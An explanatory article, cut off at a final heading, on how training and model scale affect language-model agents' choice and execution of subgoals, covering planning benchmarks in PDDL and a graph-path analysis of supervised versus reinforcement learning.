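# How Training and Scale Affect a Language Model's Choice of Subgoals

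## What makes a subgoal useful, and how to tell whether training improved it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It can also act when a program treats part of its output as an action, such as a click on a web page or a move in a simulated kitchen. The program carries out the action and returns an observation of what happened. The model then writes its next action, and this repeats until the model stops or reaches a step limit.

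Reaching a distant goal usually requires intermediate steps. To cancel an order in an online shop, for example, an agent must get to the list of orders, then the right order, then the cancel button. Each step is a subgoal if the agent aims for it because it should help reach the final goal. The planner is the model, or the part of its output, that proposes subgoals, and the executor is the model or part that takes the actions meant to reach them. One model often does both jobs in a single stream of text, while other systems use two models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between planning, which is deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution, which is carrying them out.

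More training or a larger model can improve either how an agent chooses subgoals or how well it carries them out. An agent that completes more tasks than its predecessor may be choosing better subgoals, or it may be pursuing the same ones with fewer mistakes.

### How a language model learns to act

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. That text includes many descriptions of how people carry out tasks, so a pretrained model can often propose plausible subgoals before anyone trains it to act.

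Supervised fine-tuning continues training on chosen examples, which the model learns to reproduce. Mondal and Wang (2026), in *JHiMA-WebRL*, trained a planner for web tasks this way. A stronger model wrote out the subgoals behind each recorded session, and the planner learned to produce about 76,000 such lists from only the instruction and the first screenshot. The examples are fixed, and Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that imitation fails to teach recovery from errors. The procedure also doesn't check whether the executor can reach the subgoals that the planner copies.

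In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and an algorithm adjusts it to make the rewarded ones more likely. An attempt is one run at a task from the first observation to the last (papers also write "trajectory", "rollout" or "episode"). The policy is the model's current behaviour, expressed as the probability of each possible output in each situation. Often the only feedback is an outcome reward at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must clean a plate and put it in a cabinet. The agent finds the plate, picks it up and puts it away dirty. The whole attempt gets a reward of 0, including the parts the agent got right. Working out which earlier decisions caused the failure is the problem of credit assignment.

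A critic, which is a model trained to estimate the chance of success from the current state, helps with this. The advantage of a decision is how much better it does than the average decision in the same state. If the chance of success is 0.50 and an action raises it to 0.80, its advantage is +0.30. Gao and colleagues stress that these values depend on the current policy. For example, a half-finished kitchen has a higher value under a policy that can finish the job.

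The usual algorithms are PPO and GRPO. PPO (proximal policy optimization) takes its advantages from a critic, makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable, and removes the incentive to move far from the old policy in a single update. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without the critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets the advantage

A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

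If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. A sensible subgoal in a failed attempt therefore becomes less likely, along with the mistake that caused the failure. The method relies on sensible subgoals appearing more often in successful attempts than in failed ones. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

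### A definition of usefulness

A subgoal g is useful if adopting it raises the probability that the system that will carry it out reaches the final goal:

U(g) = Pr(success if g is pursued) − Pr(success without it)

An executor that pursues g may or may not get there, so the first term splits in two (the vertical bar reads "given that"):

Pr(success if g is pursued) = Pr(g reached) · Pr(success | g reached) + Pr(g missed) · Pr(success | g missed)

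We can return to the plate and cabinet example, this time with invented numbers. An agent with no subgoal completes the task in half its attempts, and it might adopt one of three subgoals.

| Subgoal (invented example) | Pr(reached) | Success if reached | Success if missed | Success overall | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the plate first | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.73 | +0.23 |
| Open a drawer | 1.0 | 0.5 | – | 0.50 | 0 |
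| Wash the plate and put it in the cabinet | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

For the washing subgoal, the sum is 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.73. Opening the drawer is easy but doesn't change the chance of success. The last row restates the whole task, so reaching it guarantees success but is exactly as hard as the task. A useful subgoal must be achievable and must raise the chance of success once reached. The amount of visible change is a poor guide to whether a subgoal is useful. Gao and colleagues note that opening a cabinet may reveal a long list of irrelevant objects, while heating a mug may produce only one line of confirmation yet satisfy a necessary condition.

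Agents sometimes pursue subgoals that cannot help them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent in a grid world where it needed a key to get through a door, and the agent succeeded every time. In a version with no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts.

Following subgoals can also be worse than having none. *SCOPE* (2025) scrambled a quarter of the item names in the subgoals that an agent followed in a text game. The agent then won 9% of its games, while an agent without subgoals won 28%.

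U(g) is similar to an advantage, but it compares a decision with setting no subgoal rather than with the policy's average decision. If the policy's subgoals are all bad, the best of them can still have a positive advantage during training, even though setting no subgoal would be better.

### Why usefulness depends on the executor

Every probability in the definition depends on the executor. Consider a clumsier agent, also invented, that completes the task in 40% of attempts on its own. When told to wash the plate first, it succeeds at the washing 40% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is still 80% if the washing succeeds and 10% if it fails, so its overall success rate is 0.4 · 0.8 + 0.6 · 0.1 = 0.38. The subgoal is therefore worth −0.02 for this agent, compared with +0.23 for the earlier one.

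Real systems show something similar. Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, picked 158 web tasks that five models had each failed five times without a plan. They had three of those models write lists of subgoals for one another. The figures are the percentage of tasks that each pair solved at least once in five runs.

| Planner | GPT-4.1-mini executes | Qwen 2.5-VL 72B executes | Gemini 2.5 Flash executes |
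|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.1 | 5.1 | 10.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL 72B | 5.4 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 3.2 | 5.7 |

Subgoals from GPT-4.1-mini led to twice as many solved tasks when Gemini was the executor as when GPT-4.1-mini was. More importantly, the ranking of planners changed with the executor: Gemini was the best planner for GPT-4.1-mini and the worst for itself. Each individual result is weak evidence, because the counts are small (10.7% is about 17 tasks) and some of these tasks might have been solved on a sixth try without any plan. Still, the results don't support ranking planners without specifying the executor.

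### Four kinds of evidence, from strong to weak

The best way to tell whether training improved a model's subgoals is to swap planners while keeping the executor fixed. If the trained and untrained planners give their subgoals to the same executor on the same tasks, any difference in success beyond chance must come from what the planners wrote. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared planners this way in *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use*.

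A similar design estimates the usefulness of a whole plan, rather than a single subgoal, almost directly. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) gave customer-service agents either a prewritten plan for the task or a shuffled string of words from the shop's policy, with the same length and wrapper. The shuffled text controls for the effect that any added text might have on an agent's behaviour. Over 265 matched pairs of attempts, the real plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points (90% interval 1.15 to 13.36). The gain was 13.0 points on the more complex tasks and 2.1 points on the simpler ones.

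The effect of a plan again depended on the executor. Qwen gained 13.3 points with a plan and Kimi lost 1.5, although both completed between 10% and 12% of the tasks without one. These estimates are rough, and the interval for the average effect includes zero without either Qwen or DeepSeek. There is also no record of how much the plan writer knew about the tasks when writing the plans.

Another useful comparison is between an agent's own plans and plans written by people. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) reports that an agent trained to play Crafter, a survival game, completed the game by collecting diamonds when it followed human plans, but never did so on its own. Its execution was evidently good enough, at least with a person steering, so its own subgoals limited its performance.

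Swapping is harder when a single model both plans and acts, because training changes how it does both. Researchers would have to take the subgoals that the trained model writes and give them to a frozen copy of the model from before that training.

Checking whether reached subgoals predict success is easier. A judge, usually another language model, marks which subgoals the agent reached in each attempt, and the researchers test whether attempts with more of them succeed more often. Wang and colleagues found that they do for milestones in web tasks. Mondal and Wang ran this check on their planner before and after reinforcement learning. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a larger share of its subgoals completed than a randomly chosen failure, with 0.5 as chance. It was 0.836 before and 0.838 after, so reinforcement learning did not noticeably improve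 the subgoals on this measure. Task success rose from 35.1% to 37.2%, a difference that Mondal and Wang place in the range where variation between runs matters.

A big rise would have been hard to interpret anyway, because a subgoal that restates the whole task predicts success perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but has zero usefulness. Agents can also reach many subgoals without completing the task. In *LOLPlay* (2026), a test of agents in the video game League of Legends, agents met 55.5% of the subgoals in character-development tasks but completed 23.5% of the tasks. They often reached the required level or learned the required ability, but they failed all 45 checks for a personal kill.

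Counting how often a model states subgoals is an even weaker measure. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a language model to sort each step of a reasoning trace into a category, and counts a step as subgoal-setting if it explicitly proposes an intermediate target before working on it. The step counts however useful the target is, so "open a drawer" counts as much as "wash the plate". Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, had the same problem when they recorded people playing the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. Many of the subgoals they counted were single numbers ("Can I make 12?"), which can't lead to 24 without a second number that the player hadn't mentioned. Stating more subgoals can also accompany lower success. In *HiPER* (2026), an instruction to plan with subgoals cut a small model's success on household tasks from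 8.3% to 2.9% before any reinforcement learning.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measure how much a sentence in a model's reasoning affects its final answer. They generate 100 continuations with the sentence and 100 from the point just before it, keep those in the second set that open with a different thought, and compare the final answers. In 20 traces from one model on ten mathematics problems, planning sentences shifted the answers more than calculations did. The measure doesn't show whether a shift was toward the right answer or away from it, so it identifies influential subgoals, whether or not they are useful.

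Most evaluations report only final success, which is the least informative measure of subgoals. In the plate example, suppose training doesn't change the subgoal "wash the plate first" and only makes the agent more skilled, so that it now always gets the plate washed and its success rate without any subgoal rises from 0.50 to 0.65. Its success rate with the subgoal rises from 0.73 to 0.80, but the subgoal's usefulness, which is the difference between the two rates, falls from 0.23 to 0.15.

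Sinha and colleagues produced this kind of gain in a task that tested only execution. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers, and at each turn named a word whose number the model had to look up and add to a running total. The prompt supplied both the plan and the knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but without written-out reasoning even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones. Small differences in accuracy per step can become large differences in the length of task a model can complete. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one error ruins the task, a model has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. Scaling that improves execution by less than one percentage point per step could therefore make an agent look like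 a far better planner.

Success rates can rise sharply without any training. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents announce a plan and then act in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agents carried out the announced steps in order in only 22% to 27% of attempts. When a program enforced the type of plan the model had chosen, the success rate rose from 0.48 to 0.92 with the same models. Oota and colleagues attribute the gain to execution, but some of it may have another source, because the plan type that did best in ALFWorld tries several candidate plans and keeps the most promising attempt.

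The same ambiguity complicates training, because you can't tell from an outcome reward whether the planner or the executor was responsible. *Beyond Flat Policies* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for freezing a robot's planner and applying reinforcement learning only to the executor, so any gains in that stage came from better execution. In *Planner Matters!*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) froze everything except the planner.

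## Planning competition problems: successive generations of models

Since 2022, researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI older than language models, have tested language models on problems in which a program can check every step of a plan. The kinds of problem have stayed much the same, so the results show how much planning has improved from one generation of models to the next, but they give much less evidence about why.

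### Planning problems and PDDL

A formally specified planning problem has an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. The initial state is a list of facts, and the goal is a list of facts that must hold at the end. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the action can be taken, and effects, which are facts that it adds or removes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal, and it is valid only if each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken.

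Researchers usually write these problems in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). A domain file defines the actions, and a task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. In a small logistics domain, the action of loading a package might look like this:

```
(:action load
  :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?c - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?c) (at ?t ?c))
  :effect (and (in ?p ?t) (not (at ?p ?c))))
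```

The package and the truck must be in the same city. Afterwards the package is in the truck and no longer counts as being in the city. If both start in Stockholm and the goal is to have the package in London, the shortest plan has three steps:

```
(load package1 truck1 stockholm)
(drive truck1 stockholm london)
(unload package1 truck1 london)
```

Every valid plan puts the package in the truck at some point, so "package in truck" is a natural subgoal.

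In Blocksworld, the best-known domain, a hand rearranges towers of blocks on a table, holding one block at a time. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) defines four actions: pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, stack a block on another, and unstack it. The hand can take only a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top, so clearing a buried block is a subgoal of moving it.

In most of these tests, the model writes the whole plan at once, without receiving observations along the way. It acts as both planner and executor, and one wrong action can make the plan invalid.

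### The finding that language models could not plan

The early results were poor. *PlanBench* (2022) introduced a set of planning tests and found language models ineffective at reasoning about actions and their consequences. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 solved about 34% of the Blocksworld tasks. The tasks were small. An earlier version of the paper used at most five blocks, and most tasks needed no more than eight steps. People solved 78% in a preliminary trial.

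By September 2024, the best ordinary language model tested in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Llama 3.1 405B, scored 62.6% on Blocksworld. The same paper tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, meaning one trained with reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before it answers. The paper called o1 "surprisingly effective", but o1's accuracy fell quickly as the plans got longer.

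Planning researchers' opinion of language models changed within about a year. In a talk at a workshop on planning and language models, Lipovetzky (2025) said that language models can't plan in the classical sense and that reasoning models can't do it reliably. In the invited talk at the next edition, ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026), Jendrik Seipp said that the latest models beat even the strongest planning programs in several domains.

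### 360 new tasks

Seipp was referring to his own group's work. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) took eight domains from a 2023 planning competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The tasks were much larger than the early ones, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model received the PDDL files and worked examples from two other domains, and had one attempt without tools. A separate program checked every plan. An expanded version of the study added older and newer models and compared them with three planning programs.

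| Solver | Trained to reason at length | Tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 161 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 205 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 233 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 245 |
| Best planning program | – | 234 |

This refutes the claim that language models can't plan, at least for problems of this kind. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best planning program is small. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 155 tasks in the first version of the study and 161 in the expanded one, so differences of a few tasks mean little.

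Results also differed widely between domains, which the totals don't show. In the first version, GPT-5 was level overall with LAMA, a planning program that solved 204 tasks. LAMA guides its search with landmarks, which are facts that every valid plan must make true at some point, like "package in truck". In the Spanner domain, a worker walks towards a gate, cannot turn back, and needs a fresh spanner for each loose nut there. GPT-5 solved all 45 Spanner tasks, while LAMA solved 15. Collecting enough spanners on the way is an obvious subgoal from the rules, and GPT-5's perfect score suggests that it found this subgoal.

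The models still lag behind LAMA in Rovers, Sokoban and Miconic, where GPT-5 solved 14, 15 and 35 tasks and LAMA solved 34, 21 and 45. The reasons probably differ by domain. In Miconic, an elevator takes passengers to their floors, and serving them one at a time always works. With up to 470 passengers, the hard part is likely to be execution, that is, writing a very long plan without a mistake. Choosing the wrong subgoal does much more harm in Sokoban, because the agent can push boxes but not pull them, and one push into a corner can make the goal unreachable.

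Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name in the PDDL files with a random string. This makes no difference to a planning program, but it removes the hints that words like "unstack" give a language model. The number of tasks GPT-5 solved fell from 205 to 152, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell only from 245 to 231. This suggests that Gemini 3.1 Pro can work out what to aim for from the preconditions and effects alone.

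In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) disguised Blocksworld in 15 ways and gave it to QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. When the disguise used random strings, the model recognised Blocksworld, translated the strings back, and needed about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 when the disguise used misleading real words. A newer model might do the same with other well-known domains, so random strings may be a weaker test than they seem.

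Random names do make the models reason at greater length. Gemini 2.5 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks it solved than on the ordinary ones. Surprisingly, it also solved more Blocksworld tasks with random names (28) than with ordinary names (21).

DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, while LAMA ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory. The GPT-5 runs in the first version cost about $100, or roughly 14 cents a task. In 2026, Seipp thought that using a language model as the planner was rarely the best choice. *Language Model Planners do not Scale, but do Formalizers?* (2026) found that models can handle far larger problems when they only translate the task for a planning program.

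Newer models have done even better on some comparable tasks. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 tasks in a hard Blocksworld set, while the planning program Fast Downward solved 13 within its 300-second limit. The tasks were deliberately hard for planning programs, so the result is stronger evidence of GPT-5.2's ability than of which method is better in general.

### Why the series can't show what helped

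The table is not a scaling curve, because successive models differ in size, training data, reinforcement learning and thinking time at the same time, and neither OpenAI nor Google has published the models' sizes.

The largest jump, from 20 tasks to 205, is between two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025). GPT-5 reasons at length before answering and GPT-4.1 doesn't. This difference mattered more because the prompt asked for only the plan, so GPT-4.1 had to begin with the first action, while GPT-5 could still reason first. When Kharlapenko and colleagues let GPT-4.1 reason step by step, it solved 92% of their Blocksworld puzzles. Those puzzles were far easier, with only four blocks, but some of the gap between the two models in the larger study surely comes from GPT-5 being able to reason before answering.

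Kharlapenko and colleagues also provide a better comparison, since the sizes of the open models they tested are public. Each model in the table below attempted the same 300 puzzles, first with ordinary names and then with misleading words in their place.

| Model | Parameters | Further training | Ordinary names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 32 billion | To follow instructions | 38% | 0% |
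| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 70 billion | To follow instructions | 40% | 2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | To imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning | 81% | 8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70 billion | To imitate DeepSeek R1's reasoning | 66% | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 96% | 35% |

Doubling the size made little difference here, and the larger of the two models that imitate DeepSeek R1 did worse on puzzles with ordinary names. Training a model to reason made a large difference at the same size. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the models also differ in their data, and Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that some version of the disguised puzzles was in QwQ's training set. It also covers only two sizes, and the Llama and Qwen models come from different developers. Still, it shows that a large rise in planning scores doesn't require a larger model.

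Reasoning training might improve a model's judgment about what to aim for, or it might mainly get the model to write enough to use judgment it already has. One experiment favours the second explanation. As QwQ works on a disguised puzzle, its internal encoding of each action shifts away from the misleading word and towards the action's real role. The shift levels off after about 7,000 tokens, around when the model stops examining single actions and starts to chain them. Kharlapenko and colleagues fed QwQ's reasoning to the base model QwQ was trained from, and found a similar shift. In this sense at least, the base model could use the long reasoning, but it didn't produce such reasoning itself.

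More reasoning can greatly improve a model's results without any change to its training. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) gave models pictures of mazes to solve. GPT-5.4 solved 12% with reasoning switched off and 85% with it set to low, and GPT-5.5 went from 15% to 92%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 4% either way, so extra reasoning doesn't help every model, perhaps because some misread the picture.

Extra computation does not fully explain the benefit either. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on four puzzles, including Blocksworld. It gave both the same total computation, which the non-reasoning models could use for repeated attempts. The non-reasoning models did better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both failed on the hardest.

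A newer model can also score lower than an older one. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, ran several models without tools on four PlanBench domains. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% and GPT-5-mini about 77%, but the newer GPT-5.4 scored between 7% and 49% depending on the domain. La Malfa and colleagues don't state how much reasoning they allowed, and the maze results suggest that a low reasoning setting could explain a gap of this size. The grading is also imprecise, because a language model judged the plans and its scores for the same GPT-5.4 answers varied by about 7 percentage points on average across three gradings.

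### The subgoals in the models' reasoning

None of these comparisons separates the choice of subgoals from their execution, because each model carried out its own plan. The models' written reasoning gives some idea of their subgoals.

Corrêa and colleagues describe a simple Blocksworld strategy that puts every block on the table, then builds the goal towers from the bottom up. Putting everything on the table is a safe subgoal because it is always reachable and the remaining problem is easy, but it wastes moves. If blocks already in their final place stay there, the plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one, since every other block must move at least once and this strategy moves it at most twice. In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiebaux found that simple methods of this kind do much better than that bound on average, and their programs handled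 ten thousand blocks in a second. A model that solves a Blocksworld task with hundreds of blocks may therefore have needed only a standard method and careful tracking of the blocks.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, found more selective subgoals in Gemini 3 Pro. One task required block b3 to end up on block b16. In the summary of its reasoning (Google doesn't release the full text), the model lists the seven blocks above b3 and the three above b16. It then plans to clear b3, clear b16, and stack b3 on b16, without touching any other tower. Each of the ten blocks in the way takes two actions to remove and the final move takes two more, so the plan has 22 steps, the minimum possible.

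The model solved 16 of 33 steadily larger tasks, all with the shortest possible plan. It solved every task that needed up to 422 steps and only one that needed more. Its reasoning grew in proportion to the plan's length, at about 47 tokens per step. The limit seems to be execution, since the same subgoals (clear this block, then that one) would have worked in the larger tasks, but the model could no longer carry them out without error.

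Gemini 3 Pro's subgoals did get worse in a different series, where each tower held two of the blocks needed for the goal. The shortest plan moves some of these blocks straight to their final position while clearing the tower, without putting them on the table first. Gemini 3 Pro solved 18 of 50 such tasks but found the shortest plan in only five. The other 13 plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than the shortest, and Bohnet and colleagues think the model fell back on a cruder way of clearing towers.

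It also sometimes wasted steps in simpler tasks. With one goal block per tower, five of its 14 valid plans were longer than necessary, and one took 456 steps when 268 would have been enough. Success counts don't reflect this waste, but each extra step is another chance to fail. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, a plan of 268 steps is valid 76% of the time and one of 456 steps 63% of the time. The wasteful strategy can still be more useful if the model makes fewer mistakes per step when following a simple recipe.

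## Paths through a graph: copying solutions against learning by trial

Commercial models differ in too many ways for researchers to tell which change improved their planning. With a very small model, researchers can change one thing at a time and sometimes prove what the model will learn. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

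### Planning as finding a path

Wang and colleagues treat planning as finding a path through a graph, a set of points (nodes) with arrows (edges) between some of them. Each node is a state of the world, each edge is a valid move, and a plan is a path from a start node to a target node. Blocksworld with four blocks, for example, becomes a graph of 73 nodes, one for each arrangement of the blocks.

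The main experiments use a random graph of 100 nodes, where each possible edge exists with probability 0.15. The model is a single-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Each node is one token, and each training example gives the start, the target and then a path. The prompt never includes the graph, so the model has to learn the edges from the examples. Training uses about 20% of the node pairs that have a path between them, with ten random paths for each pair, and the test uses the remaining pairs.

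At every step the model chooses the next node, which is in effect a very small subgoal. A good choice has an edge leading to it from the current node and a path leading from it to the target, matching the two requirements for a useful subgoal. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) had already proved in *ALPINE* that a one-layer transformer can store both kinds of information for a whole graph if it is wide enough. When such a model fails, the cause is therefore what it learned rather than a limit on what it can represent.

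### What supervised training copies

The main theorem on supervised training assumes that the model's choice depends only on the target and the current node. This is roughly true of the trained models, which direct most of their attention to the target. Training then pushes the model towards

Pr(next node is k, given target i and current node j) = N(i, j, k) / Σ N(i, j, k′)

where N(i, j, k) is the number of times that example paths to target i go from j to k, and the sum runs over all possible next nodes k′. In other words, the model reproduces the frequencies in its examples. If no example path to target i leaves node j, the sum is zero and every output fits the training data equally well.

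Suppose the examples contain the paths A→B→C and C→D→E, but no path from A to E.

| Target | Current node | Next node in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| C | A | B |
| C | B | C |
| E | C | D |
| E | D | E |
| E | A | none |
| E | B | none |

When the start is A and the target is E, the examples don't show the model which step to take from A or B. If it took C as a subgoal, its training would cover every step, because it has been trained on both A to C and C to E. But nothing in the training requires it to set a subgoal.

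In this situation, an actual transformer adds two scores for each candidate, so its choice isn't completely random. One score is for following the current node in the examples, and the other is for appearing on the way to the target. From A, B scores higher on the first, and D and E score higher on the second. The model may therefore write D straight after A, although no edge runs from A to D.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues measured this weakness on similar graphs in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025). They sorted the test pairs into four groups by how much the model had to join pieces of different example paths. Its accuracy was 92.6% in the easiest group, 86.6% and 63.8% in the next two, and 30.8% in the hardest. The pair A and E belongs to the hardest group.

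*ALPINE* tested transformers with one to six layers and found that making the network larger did not remove the difficulty with joined paths. The paper's explanation is that inferring a connection absent from the examples moves a model's predictions away from the frequencies in those examples, which training penalises. A larger network can copy the frequencies more exactly, but training still penalises it for departing from them.

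Transformers can still learn the rules of a domain from examples. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) trained transformers to tell valid sequences of actions from invalid ones. They then extracted explicit action rules from the transformers, and a separate planning program could use these rules to work out how to combine actions to solve problems with new starts and goals.

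### What trial and error adds

Policy gradient is the basic method behind PPO and GRPO. In the version that Wang and colleagues analyse, the model writes a path and receives a reward R of 1 if the path is valid and reaches the target, and 0 otherwise. The training loss for the attempt is

loss = −R · (sum of the log probabilities of the path's tokens)

If R is 0, the loss is zero and the attempt has no effect, while if R is 1, the loss is the ordinary supervised loss. Each round of policy gradient is therefore the same as supervised training on the model's own correct paths.

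Learning by trial can still do better than supervised training, because the model keeps producing new examples. Suppose node F has edges to both A and D, and the only example path from F to E is F→D→E. The model chooses its tokens partly at random, so it will occasionally write F→A→B→C→D→E. This path is also correct, and training on it fills in the two missing rows of the table. The model can now get from A to E, although that pair never came up in training.

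In the experiments, all methods started from the same supervised model. More supervised training on the same examples steadily lowered accuracy on the test pairs, while every version of policy gradient raised it. This is good evidence that the model learned something from its own attempts that it did not learn from the fixed examples. It is weaker evidence about subgoals, because the test doesn't distinguish a move along a nonexistent edge from a valid move to a dead end.

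The Blocksworld experiment has the same limitation even more strongly. Wang and colleagues trained the model on 50,000 example paths and then compared its weights with the true edges, but did not report how many problems it solved. Supervised training missed some edges that were rare in the examples, and policy gradient recovered more of them. However, this graph has no dead ends, because every move can be undone. The result shows that the model learned more of the valid moves, but it is little evidence of how well the model chose among them.

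### Why the paths become less varied

The model trained with policy gradient eventually reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs but kept changing after that. Wang and colleagues sampled 100 paths for each pair and counted the different correct ones. The number fell throughout training until the model produced only one path per pair, which they call diversity collapse. Accuracy on the test pairs declined too.

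The cause is chance. Suppose two next nodes, B and X, are equally good, and the model picks each half the time. In ten attempts, it happens to pick B six times. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update raises the probability of B to 55%. The next ten attempts will contain 5.5 choices of B on average, which matches the new probability, so nothing pulls the model back towards 50%. Over many rounds, these chance differences add up until the model picks only one of the two nodes. Wang and colleagues prove that, once the model makes only correct choices, its distance from an even split never shrinks on average.

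The proof doesn't apply directly to GRPO, because GRPO gives every attempt an advantage of zero when all attempts in a group succeed, which would stop the drift. Variety could still disappear earlier, while groups contain both successes and failures. Wang and colleagues cite reports of a similar collapse in larger models.

A common remedy is a KL penalty, which makes it costly for the model to move away from its starting probabilities. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) For every next node k that the model still chooses, training then settles at

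q(k) ∝ q₀(k) · exp(p(k)/λ)

Here q₀(k) is the probability the starting model gave k, p(k) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after choosing k, and λ is the strength of the penalty. If two nodes have the same p(k), their exponential factors are equal, so training preserves the ratio of their probabilities and the variety in the model's choices between them.

The penalty does harm when the starting model gives a good subgoal a very low probability. If the model starts with a probability of 1% for a node that leads to the target and 99% for a dead end, training with λ = 0.1 raises the good node to 99.6%, but training with λ = 1 raises it to only 2.7%. In another experiment, reinforcement learning included pairs that were new to the model. Strong penalties kept the model from learning the new pairs, while with no penalty it forgot some of the old ones. A very weak penalty (λ = 0.0001) gave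 the best balance.

### Giving each step a value

Q-learning estimates how much reward will follow each possible move. The value of moving to node k is the reward for that move plus the highest value of any move from k. The method is well known from game-playing programs but rare in language models.

With only an outcome reward, Q-learning's accuracy fell to near zero, even on the training pairs. An invalid move is penalized only at the end, when the current node no longer shows that the move was invalid. High values therefore spread to nodes that have no edge to the next node, until all moves that don't end at the target look equally good. The proof depends on this missing information, so it wouldn't apply to a model whose estimates took the whole path into account, and it isn't a general argument against outcome rewards.

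The solution was to reward individual steps, with +1 for reaching the target and −1 for a move along an edge that doesn't exist. In the example with target E, the move from D to E is worth 1. The move from C to D is also worth 1, because the best move from D is worth 1, and the same reasoning applies to B to C and A to B. The invalid jump from A to D is worth −1 + 1 = 0. Value spreads backwards from the target, so the model learns that B is the right choice at A even if no example showed it. The proof assumes that training keeps trying every move at every node for every target, which is practical with 100 nodes but not with the states of a real web page.

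Q-learning ends up giving all good next nodes the same value, so it doesn't favour one path over another. It did clearly better than policy gradient on the test pairs, and in Blocksworld it recovered nearly all the edges. Some of its advantage over policy gradient may come from a richer reward, because Q-learning received a signal about every invalid move, while policy gradient received only the final result.

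### How far the one-layer results carry

The most important difference is that the small model, unlike a large language model, can write only the path, and not a subgoal such as "first get to C". A model that reasons in text can split the problem of getting from A to E into two problems it has already practised. The theorem therefore concerns models that must join paths without writing anything in between, and it doesn't show that supervised training leaves a model unable to use subgoals.

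Large models also handle graphs they have never seen. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the newly generated planning tasks even when the names were random, so it can't have been relying on how often one state followed another in its training data.

The account of where each method gets its information probably carries over to larger models. Supervised training depends on what the examples cover, while reinforcement learning can add correct solutions that the model finds by chance. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which larger models mostly memorised under supervised training and generalised better under reinforcement learning. Diversity collapse is less certain to carry over, because some larger models' strategies became more varied during reinforcement learning on number puzzles.

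### Training a model to look further ahead

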